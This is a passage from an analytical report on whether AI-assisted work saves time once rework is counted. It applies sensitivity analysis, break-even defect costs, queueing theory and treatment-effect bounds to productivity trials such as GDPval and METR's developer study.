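The same approach works for rework. Suppose another team in the company does log its returns, and 30 of 100 AI-assisted outputs were returned, compared with 12 of 100 unaided ones. The estimate of r for that team is 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.29. If a return takes 100 minutes to fix, the whole interval is below the estimated breakdown point of 0.30, but part of it is above that point's lower limit of 0.20, so the benchmark doesn't settle whether AI saves time. If a return takes 60 minutes, the lower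 limit is 0.33 and the benchmark supports the conclusion that AI saves time. Timing a few repairs might be more informative than enlarging the trial, provided that the two teams do similar work.

A parameter is also more useful if people can judge it from experience. Ober-Reynolds (2026), in *Robustness to missing data*, measures how well people's answers would predict whether they responded. This is a bigger concern in a survey about arrests than in one about television, because people with a criminal record have a reason not to respond. The measure is the average proportional reduction in the standard deviation of response (1 for people who respond, 0 for people who don't) once the answers are known. It is 0 if the answers don't help predict who responds and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

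Small values of the measure can represent a lot of selection. Suppose half the participants in a trial succeed and half the participants respond. If 80% of those who succeed respond and 20% of the others do, the measure is 0.20. A value of 0.05 corresponds to response rates of about 66% and 34%.

Ober-Reynolds calculated breakdown points for three randomized trials in which researchers could not follow up with some participants. The trials tested cash payments to families in Nicaragua, clubs for girls in Uganda and school scholarships for girls in Niger. The last column of the table shows how much selection is visible in characteristics the researchers knew for every participant, and total selection is at least that large.

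| Trial and outcome | Complete records | Breakdown point | Lower limit | Visible selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, work outside farming | 88% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Uganda, earning an income | 82% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Niger, early marriage | 90% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Niger, life satisfaction | 90% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Niger, dropping out of school | 90% | None | None | 0.05 |

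The trials in Nicaragua and Niger lost similar shares of their data, yet their findings differ greatly in strength. In Nicaragua, visible selection takes up 0.05 of the 0.08, and the lower limit leaves no room for further difference between the people who were found and those who weren't. In Niger, no pattern of missing answers could overturn the dropout finding, because the scholarships cut the dropout rate by 21 percentage points and only a tenth of the records were incomplete. The other two results from Niger look strong until we account for sampling error. For early marriage, the lower limit is barely above the visible selection.

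### The choice of scale

A finding can look more or less robust depending on whether the failure is measured as a ratio or a difference. With w at 100, the conclusion that AI saves time breaks down when AI raises the return rate by 30 percentage points. That means returns must rise sevenfold if 5% of unaided outputs come back (to 35%), but only by three-quarters if 40% do (to 70%). An analyst who reports only the ratio or only the difference can therefore make the same breakdown point seem remote or close. Masten and Poirier acknowledge the general problem that a conclusion can be robust on one measure of failure and fragile on another.

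The answer also depends on whether the conclusion is that an effect is not zero or that it is positive. Economists often test a regression with a ratio proposed by Emily Oster, which compares the influence of unmeasured characteristics on who gets a treatment with that of measured ones. They usually report the ratio at which the estimated effect would be exactly zero, and treat anything above 1 as robust. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, applied the test to a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party. The effect became exactly zero only at a ratio of −32, which looks extremely robust, but the data were already consistent with a negative effect at a ratio of 0.586.

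This can happen because the estimate may jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. Masten and Poirier proved that the sign can always change by the time this ratio reaches 1, unless the analyst also limits the size of the bias. The finding "the effect isn't zero" can therefore have a very large breakdown point while "the effect is positive", which is usually the finding people care about, has a small one. The 100-minute task has no such gap when the parameter is a cap on r, because the range of net savings is unbroken and only grows as the cap rises, so it includes zero before it includes any loss.

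### Assumptions that fail together

Varying one assumption at a time can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Suppose a manager thinks that repairs take 60 minutes (w) and that AI adds 25 returns per 100 tasks (r = 0.25). With w held at 60, r could rise to 0.50 before AI stopped saving time. With r held at 0.25, w could rise to 120. But if r is really 0.40 and w is 90, both are well short of those breakdown points, yet the extra rework averages 36 minutes per task. That exceeds the 30 minutes AI saves before rework, so AI wastes 6 minutes per task. A plot of the frontier would show this combination on the side where AI loses time.

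Masten and Poirier demonstrated frontiers on a survey of young men in northern Uganda, where a rebel group had abducted tens of thousands of young people and forced them to fight. Chris Blattman and Jeannie Annan, who led the survey, argued that the rebels took whoever they came across, so abduction was close to random among youths of similar age and household size. Masten and Poirier compared the wages of 288 former abductees with those of 160 other men and asked what share of men would earn more if they were not abducted.

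The answer requires two assumptions. Abduction has to be random among similar men, and the sensitivity parameter c is the most by which a man's chance of abduction may depend on what he could earn. Rank invariance also has to hold, meaning that the men who would earn the most without abduction would earn the most after it too. The parameter t is the share of men for whom this may be false. (For a trial in which AI might have saved 20 minutes on every task or helped on only half of them, rank invariance would imply 20 minutes on every task.)

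If both assumptions hold exactly, an estimated 67% of men earn more by escaping abduction. The weaker conclusion that at least 10% do holds even if c is 0.06, as long as rank invariance holds for 30% of the men. The conclusion that at least half do is much less robust. If abduction was perfectly random, rank invariance can fail for about a quarter of the men, but if c is 0.03, it has to hold for all of them. These limits allow for sampling error.

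To judge whether 0.03 is large, Masten and Poirier left out each measured characteristic in turn and recorded how much the estimated chance of abduction changed. Leaving out age changed it by up to 6.25 percentage points, and leaving out household size changed it by up to 4.03. An unmeasured characteristic with half the influence of age would be enough to undermine the claim about half the men, so the 67% estimate is less solid than it looks. The finding that escaping abduction doesn't lower wages on average had a breakdown point of 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points, which is about the same as the change for household size. They judged this finding not robust once they allowed for sampling error. The benchmark assumes that unmeasured characteristics matter no more than the measured ones.

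The slope of a frontier shows how much an analyst must tighten one assumption to relax the other and keep the same conclusion. Raising c from 0.0403 to 0.0625 reduced the largest permissible t by 6 percentage points for the claim that at least 10% of men gain, and by 17 points for the claim that at least 25% do. An analyst who has money for one more piece of evidence can use the slope to decide which assumption to check.

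Masten and Poirier also propose the area under the frontier as an overall measure of robustness, but the result depends on where the axes end. In the 100-minute task, the robust region fills 66% of the plot if w runs from 0 to 100 minutes and 43% if it runs to 200. The measure gives every combination equal weight, including ones nobody believes.

A frontier covers only the assumptions the analyst chose to vary. If the volunteers in the trial were keener on AI than the rest of the staff, the saving at handover across the company might be 24 minutes instead of 30, and the breakdown point at w = 100 would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 without any change in rework. Adding that saving as a third parameter turns the curve into a surface, which is easy to calculate but harder to show. The analyst can instead draw separate curves for savings of 30, 24 and 20 minutes on the same plot.

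## How much time does AI save when rework is not recorded?

A study that stops timing at handover counts postponed work as time saved. In the 100-minute task, the postponed work is r × w minutes, where r is the extra share of outputs that come back and w is the minutes each return takes. Productivity studies seldom record this work, but some report enough about errors to calculate how many minutes of rework per error would cancel the saving.

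### The break-even cost of a defect

In October 2026, Lijo proposed a way to do this by combining the time saved with the excess rate of escaped defects. If A is the average time to handover with AI, B is the average time without it, and δ is the increase in the share of outputs that contain an escaped defect, the break-even defect cost is

(B − A) / δ,

or minutes saved per task divided by extra defects per task. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes over those 100 tasks. Each extra defect would have to cost 600 minutes, or ten hours, to cancel the saving. A typo in an internal memo won't cost ten hours, but a wrong figure in a board paper might.

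Health economists make the same calculation when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. The researcher doesn't need to know how long a defect takes to fix, because readers can compare the break-even figure with their own repair times. The figure is useful only when AI improves either speed or quality and worsens the other. If AI is faster and lets through no more defects, it saves time however long a defect takes to fix. If it is slower but lets through fewer defects, the rule is reversed, and AI saves time overall when a defect takes longer to fix than the break-even figure.

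Defects that nobody notices cause no rework but can still do harm, so the losses from a defect include the consequences of acting on a wrong answer as well as the repair. Analysts also need to check whether completion times already include rework. In an earlier benchmark, Lijo added the time for a full redo to completion times that already included it, an error he has since corrected.

Small studies estimate δ imprecisely. Suppose an auditor finds defects in 8 of 100 AI-assisted outputs and 5 of 100 unaided ones. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +10. If the true difference is 10 points, about three hours of rework per defect would cancel an 18-minute saving. If it is zero or negative, no amount of rework per defect would. With 10,000 outputs in each group and the same defect rates, the break-even rework time would be between roughly 490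 and 780 minutes per defect.

### Consultants on a task that GPT-4 did badly

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first circulated in 2023, in which consultants worked with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers deliberately chose one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 did not do well.

| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Break-even defect cost (minutes) |
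|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 70.6% | 49 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 | 60.0% | 47 |

The consultants who had an overview of prompting saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer led to less than about 47 minutes of lost time. Redoing the task by hand takes 37.7 minutes. If someone could spot the extra wrong answers without spending any time and then redo them, GPT-4 would still save about 2 minutes per task. Any extra checking, and dealing with whatever a client had already done with the bad advice, would have to fit within those 2 minutes, so GPT-4 seems unlikely to save time overall on this task.

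The result comes from an old model, GPT-4, on a task chosen to be too hard for it. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, consultants with access to it were 25% faster and their quality scores were at least 30% higher. A manager who doesn't know which kind of task to expect can't rely on either result alone.

### GPT-5 on professional tasks

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (September 2025) announced that leading models could complete professional tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The tasks came from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. The announcement acknowledges that the figure counts only the time the model takes to generate its output, not human oversight.

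The accompanying paper, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), *GDPval*, includes the human time. In its simplest workflow, GPT-5 drafts the work, an expert reviews the draft, and the expert does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts took 404 minutes on average without AI. Review took 109 minutes and generation about 4.5. Graders from the same occupation compared the drafts with a professional's work and preferred GPT-5's 39% of the time. The average time with AI is therefore

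4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × (cost of a failed draft).

Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a failed draft requires a full redo, which takes 404 minutes. Lijo varies the rework time from zero to that of a full redo, which gives a speed-up of between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

| Assumption about the 61% of drafts that lost | Minutes with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All need a full redo | 360 | 1.12 |
| Only "bad" or "catastrophic" drafts need a full redo | 185 | 2.18 |
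| None costs anything to fix | 114 | 3.56 |

The middle row uses a second round of grading, in which other experts assessed a subset of GPT-5's losing drafts. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which suggests that the 1.12 estimate counts a lot of usable work as worthless. If the subset is typical of the losing drafts, about 18% of all drafts were unfit for use. The speed-up would then be about 2.2 times, provided the usable drafts needed no further work.

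The upper end is 404 divided by the time for generation and review, so it requires no assumption about GPT-5's quality. A perfect model that took as long to write its drafts would do no better. Instant generation would raise the limit only to 3.7. Exceeding that would require experts to review faster or skip some reviews.

Several things could put the true speed-up below 1.12. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on longer tasks, so failures probably fall on the tasks that take longest to redo. Multiplying 0.61 by the average time of 404 minutes ignores this. If GPT-5's success rate weighted by task length were 34%, the lower end would drop to 1.06, and below about 28% the workflow would be slower than working unaided. The 404-minute average also comes from experts' own reports, which other professionals checked but nobody timed. If the true average were below 291 minutes,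 the lower end would again be a slowdown. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft. The second graders rated roughly 3% of the losing drafts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the harm from one that got through could far outweigh the time a redo takes.

Other errors bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The 109-minute review time comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, and someone who had written the prompt might review the answer faster. The comparison also leaves out the review that a professional's own work would normally get. Adding 109 minutes of review to every piece of human work, including the redone tasks, moves the range to between 1.20 and 4.52.

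An expert could also ask GPT-5 for new drafts until one was good enough, which Patwardhan and colleagues estimate would make the work 1.39 times faster. They assume that every new draft has the same 39% chance of success. Better prompts might raise that chance, but the model may well fail again on a task it has already failed once.

GPT-5's scores date from 2025, and newer models do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9%. The paper defines GPT-5's 39% as wins only, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5 at 38.8% beside GPT-5.2's 70.9%, so the 39% may also include ties.

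If review still takes 109 minutes and the expert does other work while the model runs, the lower end of the range rises to about 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 2.4 for GPT-5.5, while the upper end stays at 3.7. Better drafts have therefore removed much of the uncertainty about redoing work, and most of the remaining time is review. GPT-5.2 was a little more than 11 times as fast as the experts, taking up to 37 minutes per task. An expert who waited for it to finish would have a speed-up of about 1.5 to 2.8, so the best case would be worse than GPT-5's.

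No comparable score is available for the latest models. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't list a GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, runs its own version of the benchmark and found GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. Elo ratings rank models against each other, so they don't show how often an expert would accept the work.

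### Why over-trust shortens the clock

GDPval's workflow fixes the amount of review, but in most jobs people decide for themselves how carefully to check. Lijo models that decision with a theory that the US Navy developed in the 1940s for searching the sea. A draft contains an error with probability q. The chance of finding that error within V minutes of checking is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, so each extra minute of checking adds less than the one before. An error found while checking takes R minutes to repair. A missed error takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

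Each extra minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because a draft that has survived a long inspection is probably fine. A sensible worker stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. The best checking time works out at

κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R).

Checking isn't worth the time if the error rate is below a threshold, q₀. Suppose errors take 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, and lose 600 minutes if they are missed. Then q₀ is about 0.85%. If the true error rate is 10%, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

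Suppose the worker believes the error rate is only 1%. She checks for less than a minute and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts. Her recorded time falls by about 12 minutes per task because she checks less and makes fewer repairs. But the extra errors add about 46 minutes of rework per task later, so she loses about 34 minutes overall. A worker who was ten times too pessimistic would lose only about 7 minutes, all of it to unnecessary checking.

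The exact figures depend on the search formula and on the assumption that a draft has at most one error that matters. But with any formula in which the chance of finding an error grows with checking time, people who think errors are rarer will check no longer than they otherwise would and will let through at least as many errors.

A sensitivity analysis should vary the saving at handover and the rework rate r together, because they are linked. In the 100-minute task, part of the 30-minute saving might exist only because people checked too little, which would also make r high. An analyst who keeps the saving at 30 minutes but uses a plausible r for a more careful team would be ignoring that such a team might also save less time at handover.

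The model also predicts that better AI may not reduce escaped errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the worker who judges it correctly checks for less time and still lets through 0.85%. Quality improves only once the error rate falls below q₀. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a different model. People put in less effort as AI becomes more capable, and if the AI still sometimes fails, the lost effort can outweigh the gain. Both arguments are theoretical. The consultants fit the pattern of faster and less accurate work, but over-trust isn't the only explanation, because people who know they are in an experiment have little reason to check carefully.

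### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on an AI reviewer, since an experimenter can control exactly what it is told. One Claude model drafted short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and he planted a wrong figure in some of them. Another Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, reviewed each brief and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. He told the reviewer that each lookup took 3 minutes and each error it missed would waste ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

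The true rate was 30%. When the instructions gave that rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 briefs. When they gave 3% instead, the reviewer made about 7 fewer lookups per brief and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, with a 95% interval from 10% to 35%. Using the times given in the instructions, giving the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage.

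Wrong figures got through only because the model checked less. In every review where it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. Wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs, and in 26 of 40 reviews the model described the rate as unverified but then checked nothing.

The experiment is weaker evidence about over-trust than it appears from those numbers. At a 3% error rate, checking every line isn't worthwhile, so a reviewer that follows its instructions should skip the full check. The result shows that Sonnet 5.5 acted on a false number in its prompt, which is useful to know for anyone building such a system, but people form their beliefs about AI in other ways. The reviewer also almost always looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the model of checking predicts a gradual increase.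 The test covered one reviewer model on one kind of brief, with planted errors. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the experiment couldn't measure how well the reviewer catches natural ones.

### How often does AI-assisted work come back?

The closest thing to a direct measurement of r × w comes from METR's early-2025 trial with experienced software developers. Lijo reanalysed the public data and compared how long the developers spent fixing code after a reviewer commented on it. They spent 14.9 minutes per task when allowed AI and 9.7 when not, a difference of 5.2 minutes (95% interval −0.6 to 12.1).

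The developers had expected these tasks to take nearly two hours on average, about as long as the hypothetical 100-minute task. If each return took 100 minutes to fix, r would be about 0.05, or 0.12 at the top of the interval. Both are well below the breakdown point of 0.30. On the hypothetical task, 5 minutes of rework would reduce the saving from 30 minutes to 25, and 12 minutes would reduce it to 18.

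That is reassuring, but the fixing time covers only problems that a reviewer noticed, so it leaves out bugs that users found later. It also doesn't show how easily another developer could maintain the code a year later. Repairs might take longer if the original author never fully understood what the AI wrote. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. A team of such developers could have a normal return rate but a high w.

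Unchecked work is sent back much more often. Staff at the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they use for colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Staff would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. The failure rate is partly due to how the group chose its tasks, because it had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try.

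| Evidence | What happened with AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR's developers | 5 extra minutes of fixing per task | Problems found after review |
| Consultants on a task outside GPT-4's competence | 14 to 25 more wrong answers per 100 | Whether anyone would have noticed |
| Unchecked GPT-5 drafts in GDPval | About 18 per 100 unfit for use | How often professionals' own work is unfit |
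| Unchecked work at Epoch AI | All needed revision | How long the revisions would take |

For work that a person could check, these results support values of r from about zero to 0.25. The top of that range comes from a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and programming appears to be much nearer the bottom. If repairs take 100 minutes, the whole range is below the estimated breakdown point of 0.30, but the top is above that estimate's lower limit of 0.20. For unchecked AI output, r can be close to 1, in which case AI saves time only if repairs are quick.

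### When rework delays everyone else

So far, all these calculations have added up minutes of work. A team may care just as much about how long each job waits before someone can start on it, and that depends on how unpredictable the jobs are. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory to show that AI can reduce the average work per job and still lengthen the wait. If λ jobs arrive per hour at random, and each takes T hours of a team's attention, the average wait is

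λ × E[T²] / (2 × (1 − λ × E[T])),

where E means the average. Because T is squared, a single three-hour job adds as much to the top of the fraction as nine one-hour jobs. Everyone behind it has to wait.

In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a job takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, each job takes half an hour to review, but 15% contain an error that escapes review and takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair on average. The average job then takes 51 minutes, but if one job arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the 15% for illustration, so this is not evidence that real teams have slowed down.

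In the illustration, AI lengthens the wait but shortens the working time, so a job takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion with or without AI. With the illustration's figures, AI makes the total longer only when jobs arrive at between about 48% and 67% of the rate that the team could handle by hand, and then by about a minute. When the team is busier than that, AI shortens the total because the lower average workload keeps the queue from growing.

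Rarer but longer repairs would lengthen delays. Suppose only 5% of jobs come back, but each needs seven hours of repair. The average job still takes 51 minutes, so r × w is unchanged and a productivity study would report the same saving. But with one job arriving every two hours, the average wait rises to 80 minutes and the average total time to about 131. A company that worries about delays therefore needs to know how repair times vary as well as their average.

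A busy team may also check less. Time spent reviewing one draft delays every job behind it, so as the queue grows, a draft must look riskier to be worth checking. In another illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common. The extra work lengthens the queue, and the best policy changes from checking drafts with at least an 11% chance of error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance. More errors therefore escape when more drafts contain them. A trial in which participants work without a queue would not capture this effect, and its estimate of r could be too low for a busy office.

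## Can a randomized trial show how often AI helps?

A randomized trial can estimate how much time AI saves or adds on average, but it usually can't show how many of the tasks AI helped with. METR's early-2025 trial shows how much uncertainty can remain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers were asked to work on 246 issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

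Each developer listed issues they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. They finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use any AI. They recorded how long each issue took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

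Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted that issues would take 39% less time with AI, and machine learning experts had predicted 38% less. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had sped them up.

Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown in the checks they ran. On issues with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own figures. For 27 issues with no completed review, METR had to fill in the time for later fixes. Assuming an hour of fixes for all of those issues in one condition and none in the other changed the estimated slowdown only from 19% to 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour. Developers never prompted a model in about a sixth of the recordings where they could use AI, so the 19% is the effect of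 offering AI rather than of using it.

With so few developers, the statistical method affects how certain the slowdown looks. Lijo reproduced METR's interval exactly, then tried a method better suited to few people and got one from just below zero to 42%. The result also comes from unusually experienced developers, large projects and models that are now nearly two years old. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

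### The share helped, from success rates

Suppose a very large trial finds that 60% of tasks succeed with AI and 50% succeed without it. The share of tasks helped must then exceed the share harmed by 10 percentage points, but the trial doesn't show how large either share is.

| Type of task | Pairing with the least help | Pairing with the most help |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 50% | 10% |
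| Succeeds only with AI (helped) | 10% | 50% |
| Succeeds only without AI (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Fails either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 60% of tasks succeed with AI and 50% succeed without it. In the first, every task that succeeds without AI also succeeds with it. In the second, as few tasks as possible succeed both with and without AI. That minimum is 10% of tasks, because the two success rates add up to 110%. AI therefore helps on between 10% and 50% of tasks and harms between 0% and 40%.

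Kallus (2022) gives the general rule in *What's the Harm?*. If the success rate is p₁ with AI and p₀ without it, the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. He also shows that information about the tasks can narrow this range considerably. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with success rates of 95% with AI and 90% without, and half are hard, with rates of 25% and 10%. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%. AI can harm at most 5% of the easy tasks, since only 5% fail with it, and at most 10% of the hard ones, since only 10% succeed without it. Overall, AI harms at most 7.5% of tasks and helps on 10% to 17.5%.

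Splitting the data can also reveal harm that doesn't show in the average. Suppose AI raises the success rate of junior staff from 40% to 70% and lowers that of senior staff from 60% to 50%. If each group does half the tasks, the overall rates are again 60% with AI and 50% without it. But AI must have harmed at least 10% of the senior staff's tasks, which is 5% of all tasks.

The range shrinks to a single number only if, within every group, at least one of the conditions always leads to the same result. Real tasks are rarely that predictable, so the share harmed will nearly always remain somewhat uncertain.

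### The share helped, from task times

For task times, the equivalent limits are the Makarov bounds, which date from 1981. Let T_A be the time a task takes with AI and T_B the time it takes without. F_A(y) is the share of tasks finished within y minutes with AI, and F_B(y) is the share finished within y minutes without it. The share of tasks on which AI is faster, Pr(T_A < T_B), has

lower bound = the largest value of F_A(y) − F_B(y), or 0 if that is negative

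upper bound = 1 − the largest value of F_B(y) − F_A(y), or 1 if that is negative.

If 70% of tasks meet a one-hour deadline with AI and 50% meet it without AI, then at least 20% of tasks meet it only with AI, so AI must be faster on those. The lower bound on the share of tasks where AI is faster uses the deadline that makes this gap largest. The upper bound uses the deadline with the largest gap in the other direction, because AI must be slower on at least that share of tasks.

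In the trial, half the AI tasks took 40 minutes and half took 100, while half the unaided tasks took 60 and half took 120. At 40 minutes, half the AI tasks were finished and none of the unaided ones were, so AI helped on at least 50% of tasks. The share of unaided tasks finished never exceeded the share of AI tasks finished, so the upper bound is 100%.

The bounds are often wide. In the 100-minute task, AI saves 30 minutes on average at handover, and times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes. If the times roughly follow a normal distribution, 64.6% of AI tasks and 35.4% of unaided tasks finish within 85 minutes. The gap between these percentages is largest at 85 minutes, so AI might have helped on only 29% of tasks. In that case, the tasks that would take longest without AI would have to be the quickest with it, and AI would have to slow down all the rest. That seems unlikely, because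 METR's developers could forecast fairly well which issues would take longest, with correlations of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But ruling it out requires an assumption about how a task's times with and without AI are related.

Fan and Park (2009), in *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets*, point out that checking only the two most extreme pairings doesn't generally give the right bounds. In one pairing, the slowest unaided tasks are also the slowest with AI. In the other, the order is completely reversed, so the slowest unaided tasks are the quickest with AI. In the 100-minute task, these pairings give 100% and 65%, so an analyst who checked only them would miss every value from 29% to 65%.

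Another difficulty is that rounded times produce ties, so the upper bound above may also include tasks on which AI made no difference. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) shows when counting ties changes the bounds.

Lijo calculated the Makarov bounds for METR's data, after dividing each time by the developer's forecast to partly adjust for differences in issue length. AI helped on between 2.6% and 82.1% of issues. The data are therefore consistent with AI speeding up most issues but badly delaying a few, and also with AI speeding up almost none.

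These figures leave out sampling error, which is large here. If AI had no effect on the times, samples of 136 and 110 independent tasks would still show a gap of more than 17 percentage points at some deadline about one time in twenty. The gap behind the upper bound is 17.9 points, so the evidence that AI failed to help on at least some issues is only slightly stronger than what chance would produce one time in twenty. Fan and Park show that bounds calculated directly from a sample are also biased. Searching for the largest gap tends to pick out chance fluctuations, which makes the range too narrow. They provide a correction, and *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) provides margins of error.

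METR also estimated that AI slowed down 75% of the developers. The trial can estimate an average effect for each developer because each worked on issues both with and without AI, but with only about 15 issues per developer, these estimates are very noisy. If AI slowed every developer by 19%, only about 70% would show a slowdown in a trial of this size. The 75% estimate is therefore compatible with AI having slowed everyone.

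### Three ways to average a speed-up

Even the average effect depends on how the analyst calculates it. The *mean of ratios* is the average, across tasks, of the time with AI divided by the time without it. The *geometric mean ratio* is the exponential of the average logarithm of those ratios. The *ratio of means* is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, which is the same as the ratio of total hours. In the earlier example of a slower email and a quicker report, the mean of ratios is 1.15, the geometric mean ratio is 1.10 and the ratio of means is 0.86.

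A trial that times each task once, either with AI or without it, can estimate the average logarithm of the ratio of time with AI to time without it. It can also estimate the ratio of mean times, but not the mean of the ratios, which requires both times for the same task. The average log ratio equals the average log time with AI minus the average log time without it, so each group supplies one of the two averages. The ratio of means also needs only one average from each group.

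In the trial where tasks took 40 and 100 minutes with AI and 60 and 120 without it, the mean of ratios depends on how the times are paired. If AI takes 20 minutes off every task, the mean of ratios is 0.75, a saving of 25%. If AI cuts the long tasks from 120 minutes to 40 but lengthens the short ones from 60 to 100, the mean of ratios is 1.00, or no saving. The geometric mean ratio is 0.75 and the ratio of means is 0.78 in both cases.

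Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that, for outcomes that are always above zero, the average effect on the logarithm is essentially the only measure that averages the effects on individual tasks, doesn't depend on the units and doesn't require knowing the pairing. This measure corresponds to the ratio of geometric means. The ratio of ordinary means fails the first condition because it gives more weight to tasks that take longer without AI.

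The logarithm fails for outcomes that can be zero, such as minutes of rework. Researchers often add 1 before taking logs, but the answer then depends on the units. Suppose AI raises the share of tasks that need an hour's rework from 5% to 15%, which triples the average amount of rework. Adding 1 and taking logs gives an apparent increase of 7% if the analyst measures in hours, 51% in minutes and 127% in seconds. Chen and Roth reanalyzed ten published economics studies that used a similar transformation. In five of the studies, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in a switch from dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than its original size.

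METR's headline figure of 19% is a geometric mean ratio. Lijo also calculated the ratio of means, with and without an adjustment for the developers' forecasts.

| Extra time with AI | Adjusted for forecasts | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | 19% | 23% |
| Ratio of means | 24% | 34% |

The unadjusted figures are higher partly because random assignment happened to put longer issues in the AI group. Developers had expected the AI group's issues to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. The adjustment removes that imbalance, so the adjusted column gives the better estimates.

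The 19% slowdown is the better figure for a developer who wants to know what AI does to a typical issue, and the 24% slowdown is better for an employer paying by the hour. The 19% comes from a regression on log times. Becker and colleagues explain that this regression also gives the ratio of mean times if the unexplained variation in times is the same with and without AI. In their data, the variation was somewhat larger with AI. A few very long issues raise the average time more than the average log time, and Lijo calculates that the extra variation is enough to turn 19% into about 23%. In METR's late-2025 follow-up, the ratio of means was more favorable to AI than the log regression, with time savings of 25% and 18% respectively for returning developers.

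### Timing the same task twice

If people did each task both with and without AI, researchers could calculate the mean of ratios directly from the two times. But people remember the first attempt, which distorts the time for the second.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 70 with it, and any second attempt takes 40% less time. People who start with AI take 70 minutes and then 60 without it, so AI appears to add 10 minutes. People who start without AI take 100 minutes and then 42 with it, so AI appears to save 58. If half the people follow each order, the learning effects cancel in the geometric mean ratio, which is correctly estimated as 0.70. But the estimated share of tasks helped is 50%, when AI helps on all of them.

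Even the estimated average is wrong if people learn different amounts from the two conditions. For example, they may learn more from writing code by hand than from reading what an AI wrote. If a second attempt is 10% faster after using AI but 40% faster after working without it, the estimated saving is 43% when the true saving is 30%.

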